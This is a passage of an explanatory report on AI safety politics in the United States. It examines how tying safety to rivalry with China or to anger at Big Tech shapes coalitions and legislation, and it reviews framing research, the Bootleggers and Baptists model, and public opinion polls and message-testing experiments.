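# AI safety joined to nationalism or to anger at Big Tech: what it does to coalitions and laws

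## The two frames and how a frame can change a coalition or a law

AI safety is a field of research and advocacy that tries to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Much of it concerns catastrophic risk, the chance that AI causes mass death or a permanent loss of human control, through misuse or systems that act against human wishes. Many of the people most worried about this risk expect it to come with superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all tasks. They need allies to pass laws, and in the United States they have often sought them by tying their fear to a grievance other people already hold. The two recurring grievances are rivalry with China and resentment of large technology companies.

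Tying AI safety to nationalism or to anger at Big Tech may or may not bring in more supporters. If it does, the resulting laws may make AI safer, or they may give the new allies what they already wanted, such as chip restrictions, faster development, or bans on data centers.

### The two frames

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that makes some considerations weigh more than others. The nationalist frame presents AI as a contest between countries, above all the United States and China, for security, jobs or industrial leadership. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a clear example from January 2025. The day after attending Donald Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the Pentagon contractor Scale AI, ran a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War," with a code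 linking to a five-point plan.

Dario Amodei, who worries about catastrophe, has used the same frame as Wang, who was not campaigning about it. His company, Anthropic, was founded by researchers who left OpenAI because its pace alarmed them. Amodei has warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it builds powerful AI first, and he wants tighter limits on the chips it can buy.

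The anti-Big-Tech frame presents AI as a problem of a few rich companies holding too much power over workers, markets and government. Guardrails Alliance, funded by AI-industry employees and teachers' unions, is a super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. After the November 2026 elections, it said its goal was "to make AI money politically toxic," as quoted in *The AI factions* (Gage 2026), a field guide from the Higher Ground Institute, which Gage directs.

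American AI companies are seen as competing for the country in the nationalist frame, and as wrongdoers in the frame built on anger at Big Tech.

### How a frame moves people

In a laboratory experiment reported in *Media Framing of a Civil Liberties Conflict and Its Effect on Tolerance* (Nelson, Clawson and Oxley, 1997), participants watched one of two local news stories about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One story treated the rally as a matter of free speech, the other as a disruption of public order. People who watched the free speech story expressed more tolerance for the Klan than those who watched the public order story. Presumably few of them learned anything new about either value, but the story suggested which one applied to the rally.

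A frame can also change salience, which is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, regardless of which side they take. A voter who favors regulating AI but ranks it twentieth among her concerns adds little to a campaign for regulation until it moves up her list.

Experiments like the Klan study measure how individual viewers respond to a single story. They leave out organizations, which sociologists of protest study. *Frame Alignment Processes, Micromobilization, and Movement Participation* (Snow, Burke Rochford and colleagues, 1986) draws on fieldwork with two religious movements, the peace movement and several neighborhood movements. It argues that people take part in a movement only when its way of seeing an issue lines up with their own, and it names four processes that bring this about. Amplification plays up values people already hold, and transformation replaces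 old understandings with new ones. The other two, bridging and extension, matter most for alliances.

Benford and Snow (2000), in *Framing Processes and Social Movements*, define frame bridging as linking frames on an issue that are ideologically compatible but have no organizational connection. West German campaigners against the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund did this when they joined their message to those of peace, ecology, women's, neighborhood and labor groups. Frame extension goes further, stretching a movement's message past its main interests to include whatever the movement thinks potential recruits care about.

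Whether two frames are congruent depends on the policy. Someone who fears losing control of AI and someone who fears a Chinese lead may both want to keep advanced chips out of China, but they disagree about whether American companies should slow down. So using the nationalist frame can be bridging for one bill and stretching for the next. Benford and Snow cite studies in which stretching a frame set off disputes inside movements over ideological purity, efficiency and turf. In the American labor movement of 1866 to 1886, the members themselves stretched the frame, which destabilized the movement when its leaders found the wider message unpalatable.

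Benford and Snow's review also helps explain how a message can shape a law. Naming a problem's cause tends to narrow the remedies that seem reasonable. Groups in the nuclear disarmament movement of the 1980s quarreled bitterly over the cause, variously blaming the defense industry, runaway technology, capitalism, or one or both superpowers. With AI, people who see China as the danger can come to favor holding China back, while those who see a handful of billionaires as the danger can come to favor reducing their power. Neither remedy requires anyone to test an AI model. Research on framing rests largely on case studies, however, and Benford and Snow note that few of them examine framing attempts that failed.

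### Three ways an alliance can end

An alliance may widen support enough to pass a safety measure, meaning a rule that requires AI developers to test, secure, report on or limit their own systems, or to be able to shut them down. It may instead lead to substitution, where support raised for one goal produces a law that serves an ally's different goal. It may also split the safety movement or discredit it, for instance by persuading one party that warnings of catastrophe are a political tactic of the other.

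Real cases can mix these. A single bill may contain a weak testing rule and a provision that strongly favors an ally, and the people who wrote the testing rule may split over whether the trade was worth it. Many campaigns produce no law, and then what matters is whether the alliance left its members better or worse placed to try again.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

The simplest model of substitution comes from the economist Bruce Yandle. In 1976 he joined a federal council that reviewed proposed regulations, expecting to teach regulators some supply and demand, but many of them already knew it. More surprisingly, the industries facing costly rules did not always oppose them, and some feared he would get rid of the rules.

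Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) starts from laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobbied for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, supported them because the laws shut down their competition. Regulators were content because the rule was easy to administer.

Sixteen years later, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle added that in an alliance the moral party tends to care about the principle, while the commercial party cares about the details. Bootleggers wanted a ban on legal selling on Sunday and would never have backed a ban on drinking.

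His best illustration is the 1977 Clean Air Act, which made every new coal-fired power plant install expensive scrubbers, devices that clean the exhaust, even if it burned low-sulfur coal. Eastern producers of high-sulfur coal celebrated, because a plant that must have a scrubber has less reason to buy cleaner coal. Most environmental groups celebrated too. The law hurt miners of low-sulfur western coal, electricity customers and, in some cases, people who wanted clean air.

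For AI, the details include which companies a rule covers and whether it applies to American developers or only to Chinese buyers. An advocate who makes the moral case and leaves the drafting to an ally is in the same position as the environmentalists in 1977.

Yandle's model fits so many cases after the fact that it can hardly rule any out. He half admits this when he writes that, once explained, bootleggers and Baptists "seem to come out of the woodwork." The model also doesn't treat the alliance as a swindle. Yandle thinks neither moral appeals nor campaign money can win regulation alone, so a safety advocate could take this as advice to find a bootlegger. In AI, it is often hard to tell the bootleggers from the Baptists. Anthropic, for example, sells AI, warns about it, and funds candidates who would regulate it.

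The moral half of the pair can also change while the commercial half stays the same. *Bootleggers & Baptists*, a 2018 review by a former government economist, concludes that the moral arguments that win vary dramatically from one administration to the next. Conversely, the same nationalist argument can support opposite policies. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer, "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." Transformer reports that under the Biden administration, beating China meant denying it advanced chips, while under the second Trump administration it became a reason to deregulate and to sell American chips abroad. In 2024 a website funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz used the China argument against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety testing of powerful models.

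### The early warning about race talk

If both sides can use the frame, safety advocates who adopt it may strengthen it for their opponents. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh raised a more basic worry in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), years before most of these fights. They assessed the risks of both an actual race between countries to build AI and the story that one is under way. Racing could reward cutting corners on safety and governance and make conflict more likely. They granted that the rhetoric had some basis, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced ambitions for global leadership. But they wanted researchers to look for other ways to talk about the rush to build AI that would encourage collaboration.

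In *AGI*, slides from the following year, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) separated the concerns further into safety, fair and beneficial deployment, the sharing of expertise, tension and conflict, and what happens if somebody wins. The last concern would remain even if every competitor raced carefully.

Talk of a race could do damage on its own. Verity Harding, who directs a Cambridge University project on AI and geopolitics, describes the rule that leaders follow once they believe in a race as "don't slow down, and don't help anyone else speed up," according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. Sacks gives an example from Shanghai in the summer of 2025. The White House had just declared a race for global dominance in the first line of its new AI plan, and a Chinese participant at one meeting said this made things very hard for people in China who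 were arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one remark at one meeting, but it illustrates the mechanism Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had in mind, in which talk in one capital weakens the cautious side in another.

Later writers have applied the argument to superintelligence. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that the usual case for racing defeats itself because, if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race to build it raises the risk of war between great powers, of losing control of the technology, and of undermining liberal democracy at home. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing encourages secrecy and makes joint safety research harder, and that officials might come to accept a double-digit chance of losing control if they thought the alternative was falling behind.

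These arguments are strongest if the race is partly imaginary. Transformer argues that it is, noting that China's main AI strategy never mentions superintelligence, though its latest five-year plan mentions exploring paths to general AI. The article is not independent support for Ó hÉigeartaigh, because its writer is working on a paper with him. Someone who thinks the race is real will answer that polite language won't stop it, and that limits on China's chips might give safety work the time it needs. Observing competition between the two countries cannot settle this, because a real race and a self-fulfilling story would both produce it.

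### The camps and what "safety" means to them

Gage sorts American AI politics into six factions rather than a simple left and right. An earlier edition of Gage's guide, *AI Factions*, has a glossary of words whose meaning changes from one faction to the next. It defines "safety" for only four of the six, so the last two entries below are inferred from what the guide records about those factions' aims.

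| Faction | Who is in it | What "safety" means to it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety | Anthropic and its donors; groups that want development stopped | Preventing extinction |
| AI Ethics | Critics of unfair AI systems, with influence but no election money | Ending bias and discrimination |
| MAGA Populists | Nationalists from Trump's base | Protecting children |
| Tech Right | Investors such as Marc Andreessen; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | A disguise for rules that favor big incumbents |
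| AI Populists | Tech workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | Taking power from the companies |
| Pragmatists | People who shape the text of bills | Whatever the clause in hand requires |

The right is the most visibly divided. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes a split, with Elon Musk, Andreessen and their allies in Congress on one side and populists such as Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and the broadcaster Tucker Carlson on the other. That split makes cross-party alliances possible, and Bannon has even shared a stage with Senator Bernie Sanders. The safety camp is also divided, between people who want to shut down frontier development and people who place their hopes in Anthropic.

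Coalitions can also overestimate what an ally will deliver, because an organization can adopt a faction's language without having its support. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) reports that the group Humans First says it represents the MAGA base, but a source familiar with the administration said nobody in the group had any influence in the White House.

### Four kinds of law

Members of these camps can agree that something must be done about AI and still want very different laws. Safety measures apply to developers. Export controls are government restrictions on selling goods or technology to certain countries. Here they apply to companies that sell advanced chips, and they leave American developers free to train whatever they like. Antitrust and liability measures are a third kind. Antitrust measures restrain or break up dominant firms, which could increase the number of competitors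 without making any of them more careful. Liability measures let injured people sue. They are closer to safety measures because the fear of damages may make developers cautious, but a court can do little after a catastrophe.

The fourth and last kind is the moratorium, a temporary ban on an activity such as building data centers. It may slow the growth of computing power, or it may move the construction elsewhere. Politicians also use the word for a temporary ban on states passing AI laws. That is a form of preemption, a federal law or order that stops states from making or enforcing their own rules. The Tech Right has tried to get preemption through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense bill, to which legislators attach unrelated measures because Congress passes it every year.

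So support for one of these does not imply support for another. A senator can back chip controls so that American companies can develop AI faster. A homeowner can vote against a data center because of her electric bill and have no view on whether AI could cause human extinction. Construction unions may share the general anger at tech companies, but Gage finds that they resist data center moratoriums because their members want the jobs. Even groups that both demand "accountability" can want different things. In her glossary, the word means testing models to the AI Safety camp, and antitrust cases and subpoenas to the AI Populists.

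### What followed a frame and what it caused

The 2026 elections show how hard it is to credit a frame with a result. Two AI Populist groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, spent against ten candidates between them, and all ten lost. But most of the ten were Republicans, in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, and Gage warns that the money and the wave "are hard to separate." Another network, funded by Anthropic, backed candidates in both parties. The Democrats it backed won and the Republicans mostly lost, which suggests that party accounted for much of the outcome.

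When a law passes after a campaign adopts a frame, it is similarly hard to tell whether the frame was the cause. An event, an election or a well-placed committee chair may have mattered more. Campaigners also choose frames that are already popular, so their popularity may explain both the choice of frame and the success. Survey experiments avoid this problem by assigning messages at random, but they measure opinion, and researchers cannot run the same kind of experiment on Congress.

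Evidence that a frame changed a law is stronger if an ally joined after the frame appeared and gave it as the reason, if that ally's particular demand was then written into the law, and if a similar bill without the frame had failed in similar conditions. Few political fights offer all of this evidence. When we know only the order of events, the frame is one of several possible explanations.

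## Surveys and experiments on the race with China

A simple experiment could show whether talk of a race with China raises or lowers support for safety measures. Researchers would give one group an argument for testing AI models that cites the race, give another group no argument, and compare how many people in each wanted the tests. The main published experiments are similar, but they measure support for military spending, trade or a tougher foreign policy. Most of the evidence on safety measures comes from polls.

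### Four versions of an arms race

*AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, from the Center for the Governance of AI, describes an experiment that Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran on 2,000 Americans in 2018 through the polling company YouGov. Everyone read that leading analysts saw an AI arms race beginning, with the United States and China spending billions on surveillance, autonomous weapons and other military systems. A control group of 510 people read nothing more, while three other groups of about 500 each also read a short news article.

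The nationalist article argued that the government should spend much more on AI research to stay ahead of China, and quoted a leaked memo that compared China's effort to the Manhattan Project. The arms-race-danger article warned that the two countries might rush out military systems they could not fully understand or control. It ended with Elon Musk calling competition for AI superiority the most likely cause of a third world war. The Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B* shows that the common-humanity article repeated the warning about military systems word for word, but ended with Stephen Hawking saying that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilization or, if properly managed, could do good for the world.

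Respondents then said how far they agreed with two statements. The first was that the US should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The second was that the US should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of a race, for instance by agreeing on common safety standards, even if it had to give up some of its advantages.

Neither the nationalist article nor the common-humanity article had a detectable effect on either answer. Only the article on the dangers of an arms race changed opinions. Zhang and Dafoe reported that it reduced agreement with military investment by 27%.

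The drop is 27% of the control group's average score, not 27 percentage points. Respondents answered on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and the researchers gave anyone who answered "don't know" the average score of the whole sample (Center for the Governance of AI, 2019). Applying this method to the published tables gives an average of about 0.61 in the control group and 0.45 among people who read the danger article, a drop of about a sixth of a point on a scale that spans four points. The share who agreed with military investment fell only from 49% to 46%, while the share who disagreed rose from 14% to 20%.

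There are other reasons for caution. The Musk and Hawking articles differed only in their closing quotations, but only one had an effect. Perhaps the mention of a world war mattered, or Musk himself did, or the result was partly luck, since the researchers tested three articles against two statements. Zhang and Dafoe registered their analysis in advance, which kept them from picking out a flattering result afterwards but does not rule out chance. The control group had also just read about an arms race, and a nationalist article may have little effect on people who read a minute earlier that China is spending billions.

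The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because it took place four years before the US first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China and most participants had never used a chatbot. One lasting pattern, though, is that people who wanted to outspend China were about as likely as anyone else to want to cooperate with it (the correlation between answers to the two statements was −0.05).

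### What fear of China does to party loyalty and to trade

A nationalist frame might win allies in one party and lose them in the other. *Do External Threats Unite or Divide?* (Myrick 2021) reports some evidence of this from a 2019 experiment, in which a warning about China attributed to the Trump administration pushed Democrats and Republicans further apart.

Yeung and Xu, in *Do external threats increase bipartisanship in the United States?*, repeated the exercise in September 2023 with 3,335 Democrats and Republicans. Three groups read that the risk of conflict with China was higher than at any time since the Cold War, that China was building a world-class military, and that it was stealing information and subsidizing its companies. One group read that this warning came from the Biden administration, another that it came from the Trump administration, and the third that it came from nonpartisan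 experts. A fourth group read nothing.

The warnings raised support for tougher policies among both Democrats and Republicans, whoever issued them. These policies included higher military spending, limits on scientific exchange with China, less trade, and money for American companies in strategic industries. Yeung and Xu think their result differs from Myrick's because the parties had come to agree about China in the meantime. The warnings did not reduce the dislike between Democrats and Republicans. They also did not significantly increase the number of people who saw China as a threat, which suggests that, like the news stories about the Klan rally, they mostly changed which considerations came to mind.

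This is encouraging for AI safety advocates in one way, because Democrats were not put off by a warning with Trump's name on it. But the warnings raised support for a harder line on China. Subsidies for strategic companies could speed up AI development, and limits on scientific exchange would make joint safety research harder. The experiment was not about AI, and only the people who read a warning had to write down their thoughts about it, so the writing may account for some of the effect.

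Fear of China does not always make people want to cut ties with it. Bulman (2022), in *Instinctive Commercial Peace Theorists?*, surveyed 1,015 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, about the tariffs that the US began imposing on Chinese goods in 2018. People who thought the two countries had entered a new Cold War, or who worried about an actual war, were more likely to say they had become less supportive of the tariffs since 2018. Bulman argues that many of them see trade as a way to prevent war.

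The evidence for this is a correlation, and it depends on people remembering in 2021 what they had thought three years earlier. Bulman randomly assigned one group to read that countries that trade more are less likely to fight, and its members became more likely to believe this about China. People who already saw a Cold War were less affected, perhaps because they had reached the same conclusion on their own. No group read a message presenting trade as a security threat, so the study can't show what such a message would do. The same security-minded respondents were also more likely to choose containing China, or putting political pressure on it, as the main goal of American trade policy, though worry about China apparently doesn't lead everyone to the same policy.

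### How much Americans care about leading

Recent polls show that most Americans want their country to lead in AI, though how strongly depends on the question. The Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a survey of 3,488 adults, conducted from June 22 to 28, 2026, in which 43% said it was extremely or very important for the US to be the world leader in developing AI, 34% said it was somewhat important, and 22% said it was not too important or not at all important. Among Republicans and people who lean Republican, 54% chose one of the top two answers, compared with 34% of Democrats and people who lean Democratic. Older people considered US leadership much more important than younger people did.

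Pew also asked which country was ahead, and 12% said the US, 36% said China and a third were not sure. A larger share of Democrats than Republicans thought China was ahead (43% to 30%), yet Democrats cared less about the US leading. Telling people that the US is behind may therefore do little to make them want it to lead.

*Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports a survey by RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the US government. In the spring of 2025, 2,000 people rated the importance of American leadership in AI from 0 to 10. 72% gave it at least a 6, and 37% gave it a 10. RAND concludes that the public agrees with the White House that AI is a contest the US must win.

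The two surveys' results are closer than they look. Pew's total rises to 77% when it includes people who called leadership "somewhat" important. A person who gives American leadership a 6 out of 10 is in RAND's majority, but probably wouldn't call it "very important" to Pew. Neither organization asked what people would give up for leadership, and someone can rate both leadership and safety a 10, so RAND's question doesn't fully support its conclusion.

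RAND found that people who said they knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were no more or less worried than others about China taking the lead. RAND infers that this worry comes from general feelings about China and has little to do with AI.

### When voters must choose

*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports a survey of 2,702 registered voters that the polling firm Change Research conducted from April 3 to 7, 2026. When asked to choose, a majority preferred stricter rules for AI even if these might let China take the lead. Republicans were more resistant than Democrats and independents, but more Republicans favored regulation than opposed it.

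The same firm had surveyed 2,299 voters in March 2025. Most wanted to keep America's lead and to slow China's AI development. Most also wanted stricter rules at home, even if they made American companies less competitive.

Ratings and forced choices can give different results without contradicting each other. A voter who rates American leadership 8 out of 10 and safety rules 9 supports both in a ratings survey, but if a pollster makes her choose, she counts only as a voter for safety. Ratings show which goals people find attractive, but they tend to be generous because people give up nothing by agreeing. Forced choices show which goal people would keep if they had to drop one, but they give a slight preference the same weight as a strong one. Politicians can therefore accurately cite ratings to claim a mandate for racing, while advocates accurately cite forced choices to claim a mandate for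 slowing down.

Answers to a forced choice also depend on how the pollster describes the options. Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters on March 9 and 10 which was the bigger risk: letting companies develop AI with limited regulation, or imposing strict regulations that might let a country like China become the world leader. Of those voters, 43% chose limited regulation, 33% chose strict regulation, and 23% were not sure. This 10-point margin is far narrower than those safety campaigners usually quote. The question mentions the danger of losing to China but no specific danger from unregulated AI. Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to choose limited regulation as the bigger risk, by 48% to 42%, whereas Change Research found the reverse.

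Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reports on another poll from the same month, in which Americans rated each issue separately. More of them supported AI guardrails and copyright protection than thought it important to lead China in technology. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative groups whose members' work AI threatens, paid for the poll.

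### An experiment that takes the choice apart

A forced choice between two packages doesn't show which part of a package people liked. In a conjoint experiment, researchers instead build many packages by combining the same parts at random, then ask people to choose between pairs. Because the combinations are random, if packages with a certain part win more often, that part must itself be attracting people.

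In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a survey experiment they ran in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. The eight possible proposals for regulating AI varied in whether they aimed to protect people's safety against AI harms or to strengthen innovation, whether governments or technology companies wrote them, and whether they applied nationally or internationally. Each person saw nine pairs of proposals, three each about AI at work, in policing and in war. For each pair, they chose a favorite and rated both proposals from 1 to 7.

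The researchers then calculated how often people chose proposals with each feature. If nobody cared about a feature, the figure would be 50%. Across the seven countries, people chose proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time and proposals aimed at innovation about 44% of the time, a gap of 12 percentage points. This gap understates the preference, because both proposals had the same purpose in about 43% of pairs. When the purposes differed, people must have chosen the safety proposal about six times in ten. The other two features mattered about a quarter as much, with people leaning slightly toward governments over companies and toward international over national rules.

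Even proposals with the less popular features were rated above the middle of the scale, so people who chose safety over innovation were not opposed to innovation. American respondents were among those who favored safety most strongly. They preferred government rules to company rules but had no clear preference between national and international rules. Across the whole sample, left-wing and right-wing respondents wanted much the same kinds of rules.

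The experiment bears on China only indirectly. Opponents of regulation usually link the race to innovation, but Lundgren and Tallberg never told participants that safety rules might let a rival get ahead. Someone who ranks safety above innovation in the abstract could put innovation first after hearing that it would happen in China. The forced-choice polls suggest that many Americans would still put safety first, although Napolitan's poll suggests that the majority is smaller than the conjoint experiment implies.

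### The AI Policy Institute's survey

The most detailed recent poll on these choices comes from the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns on AI as well as polling about it. In the institute's *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds*, its director, Daniel Colson, uses polling to argue that voters support "smart export controls." Public Citizen, also a campaign group, cites a July 2024 poll by the institute in its *AI Polling Memo* (2026) as proof that Americans reject competition with China as a reason to leave AI unregulated. The institute's figures may still be accurate, but it chose the questions, so their wording is worth checking.

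*The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports an AI Policy Institute survey of 1,007 likely voters, conducted on June 10 and 11, 2026. The institute recruited them from opt-in online panels and weighted the results to match the electorate. It asked about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%.

| Question | For oversight | Against, or for the lighter option | Democrats for oversight | Republicans for oversight |
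|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory guardrails or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 82% | 77% |
| Support or oppose mandatory safety tests before release | 71% | 13% | 72% | 72% |
| Safety review or helping US companies move quickly | 69% | 19% | 74% | 62% |
| Formal review, like that for new drugs, or light-touch oversight | 68% | 20% | 76% | 64% |
| Required or voluntary government review | 65% | 22% | 70% | 62% |
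| Support or oppose a formal safety review before release | 65% | 19% | 64% | 66% |
| Government-led or company-led standards | 62% | 24% | 67% | 61% |
| Support or oppose government testing for national security risks | 59% | 23% | 56% | 65% |

The AI Policy Institute treats the table as evidence that support for oversight survives changes in wording. The table does show that support isn't an accident of one question, but it can't show the effect of any particular wording, because the policies and the opposing arguments also change from row to row. The questionnaire in the institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives no sign that the institute split its sample, so the same people seem to have answered all eight questions, and people who have just endorsed safety reviews tend to stay consistent in their later answers.

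National security doesn't stand out as a persuasive argument. The question most focused on it, about testing models for their usefulness in cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks, got the least support. Republicans supported that testing at about the same rate as a general safety review, while Democrats supported it less. But the case for mandatory safety tests also included an argument about stopping adversaries from exploiting American technology, and the parties were level at 72% on that question.

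The question about helping American companies comes closest to testing the China frame as an argument against safety rules. It contrasted leaders who wanted to help American companies "stay ahead of foreign competitors" with officials who feared serious national security risks from unreviewed models. Voters chose safety review by 69% to 19%. Yet 71% of the same sample ranked keeping AI from America's enemies and maintaining its strategic advantage above giving developers the freedom to innovate. Since the two shares add up to 140%, at least 40% of the sample must have chosen both safety review and strategic advantage. These voters evidently did not see staying ahead of China as a reason to leave American companies alone.

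### Export controls and an off switch

Republicans and Democrats differed more on export controls than on controlling AI itself. The institute found that 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats favored restricting the sale of AI software and hardware to China, Russia and other adversaries. A guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI systems had the support of 83% of Republicans and 88% of Democrats.

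The 11-point gap between Republicans and Democrats in June is only weak evidence that the nationalist frame brings in Republicans while the fear of losing control appeals to everyone, because it is only a little larger than chance could produce. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) lists 362 Democrats and 339 Republicans, and after weighting, groups of that size could differ by about nine points on this question through sampling error alone. The institute's separate polling gives the idea some support, since 77% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats backed a bill to make allies match American limits on selling chipmaking equipment to China.

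Question wording and order also inflate the 86% overall support for an off switch relative to the 64% for export controls. The institute gave voters arguments for and against export controls, including possible harm to American companies. For the off switch, it asked them only to agree or disagree with a statement, just after statements about the risk of losing control of AI. More voters would probably have opposed an off switch if the question had mentioned that a company might have to shut down a service used by hospitals and banks.

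When voters in the institute's survey had to choose between no regulation and a temporary ban on building more powerful AI, 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans chose the ban. That 17-point gap is wider than the one on export controls, which the institute calls the widest partisan gap in the survey.

In one question, the institute asked whether companies building powerful models should have to protect them with strong cybersecurity to keep the technology from foreign governments. Seventy percent said yes and 14% said no, with 71% of Republicans and 65% of Democrats in favor. Such a rule would bind American developers, and people who fear catastrophe have good reason to want it, because thieves could remove a stolen model's safeguards. The question is the clearest example in these polls of what Benford and Snow would call bridging, because it links a foreign threat directly to a safety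 measure. The institute did not ask a version that left out foreign governments, so the poll doesn't show how much mentioning them added to support.

International rules have less support than domestic oversight. The institute asked whether the US should work with other countries on shared safety standards, and told voters that opponents feared such agreements would slow America down while China carried on without restrictions. Support was 55%, lower than for any of the eight forms of domestic oversight, and only 49% among Republicans. In a Fox News (2026) poll from May 15 to 18, 51% wanted to coordinate AI rules with other countries and 49% wanted to act alone. About six in ten Democrats favored coordination, and about six in ten Republicans favored acting alone. Americans in the seven-country experiment were also undecided, even though it did not mention China. If talk of a race weakens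 support for any kind of safety measure, it is most likely to weaken support for international rules, the kind Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh most wanted to protect.

### A ban against a ban's alternatives

The institute also asked voters about local AI data centers. When the choice was between banning them and allowing them with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban and 21% chose to allow them. When the alternative to a ban was data centers whose AI systems had to meet safety, security and transparency requirements, 38% chose the ban and 47% chose the regulated centers. Support for the ban fell by about 20 points in both parties, from 63% to 44% among Democrats and from 49% to 29% among Republicans.

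In this question, about a fifth of voters gave up a ban on data center construction in return for rules on AI systems and help for workers, such as retraining. The offer did not address electricity bills, the grievance of many people who live near data centers. The institute bundled the two promises, so the help for workers may be what persuaded these voters.

Support for a ban on more powerful AI fell even further when voters had another way to restrain it. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% chose the temporary ban, but only 21% did when the alternative was mandatory guardrails. Some of the support for a ban is therefore opposition to doing nothing, and how much depends on what other options legislators offer. Only 16% of voters said that states should not be allowed to regulate AI, the strictest form of preemption.

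## Message tests on jobs, children, extinction and company power

Safety advocates who would rather not talk about China can appeal to domestic grievances, such as lost jobs, harm to children, or the wealth of a few technology companies. Linking AI to something people already worry about might make it a more important issue to them. Several groups have tested such messages against warnings of extinction and have mostly found that they draw in more people. The groups have learned much less about which laws these new supporters would want.

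### Eighteen messages in competition

The Seismic Foundation, an advocacy group concerned with AI risk, surveyed 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025, asking which messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*). The survey tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction, and existential risk, which includes human extinction.

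The researchers used maximum difference scaling. In each of 15 rounds, each person saw a new random set of four messages and chose the most and least compelling. The simplest way to score a message is to subtract its "least compelling" picks from its "most compelling" picks and divide by the number of times it appeared. If a message appears 1,000 times, and people pick it as most compelling 350 times and least compelling 150 times, it scores (350 − 150) / 1,000, or +0.20. People choosing at random would pick it about 250 times each way, for a score of about zero. In the Seismic survey, each message appeared about 3,500 times.

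The method prevents people from calling everything important, as they tend to do in ratings. But the scores are relative. Each screen has one winner and one loser, so some theme must finish last even if all 18 messages would move people to act.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. The three messages about children had the most similar scores. Messages about weapons did moderately well. People more often picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling. Existential risk came last, and it was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

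Weapons messages were among the weaker ones and appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Mass-casualty weapons are one form of catastrophic risk, so at least part of the safety movement's case has an audience on the right when presented as a national security issue. Inequality, the theme closest to anger at Big Tech, appealed most to people aged 25 to 34 and did poorly overall. In an earlier Seismic survey of five countries, 42% of people said AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% said they did. Distrust of the companies is evidently common, but it may not be enough to make people act.

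Despite the high score for jobs, people in Seismic's focus groups rarely connected the danger to politics. They cared deeply about their jobs but often thought it was up to them to retrain. A British trial also suggests limits to the jobs message. Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest movements, ran the trial in March 2026, randomly assigning 3,467 adults to read about different AI harms. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, environmental harm scored 100 on the trial's index of willingness to act, jobs 58 and extinction 14. Extinction did badly in both countries. Seismic had no environmental message, so its ranking might have looked different with one.

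Trippenbach and colleagues offer three reasons for this. People avoid thinking about their own deaths, they underestimate exponential growth, and they find it hard to engage with a danger that has no connection to their own lives. The researchers concede that they have no direct experimental evidence that these tendencies explain reactions to AI. The 1983 television film *The Day After* changed opinions about nuclear weapons by showing a nuclear war, but the researchers argue that its viewers knew about Hiroshima and that many had lived through the Second World War.

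A short message in a contest may also be a poor test of an unfamiliar argument. In a pilot study that Wilson described on the Effective Altruism Forum, people spent about three minutes reading an article on superintelligence. Afterwards, 52% were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risk, and 56% were moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. A pilot is weak evidence, but it is consistent with Seismic's results if extinction persuades people poorly as a slogan and better when explained. The LessWrong post also cites experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, in which stories about existential risk raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about immediate harms. Advocates who begin with jobs could therefore bring up extinction later without reducing concern about jobs.

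### Executives' warnings and a real incident

Advocates who plan to do this still have to convince people that a catastrophe could happen. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers two rounds of focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women, one in late July 2026 and the other in August. In a dial test, participants turn a dial while listening to a script to show how they feel about each part. The script began with current problems, including jobs, data centers and harm to children, then moved to catastrophic risks and ended with proposed rules.

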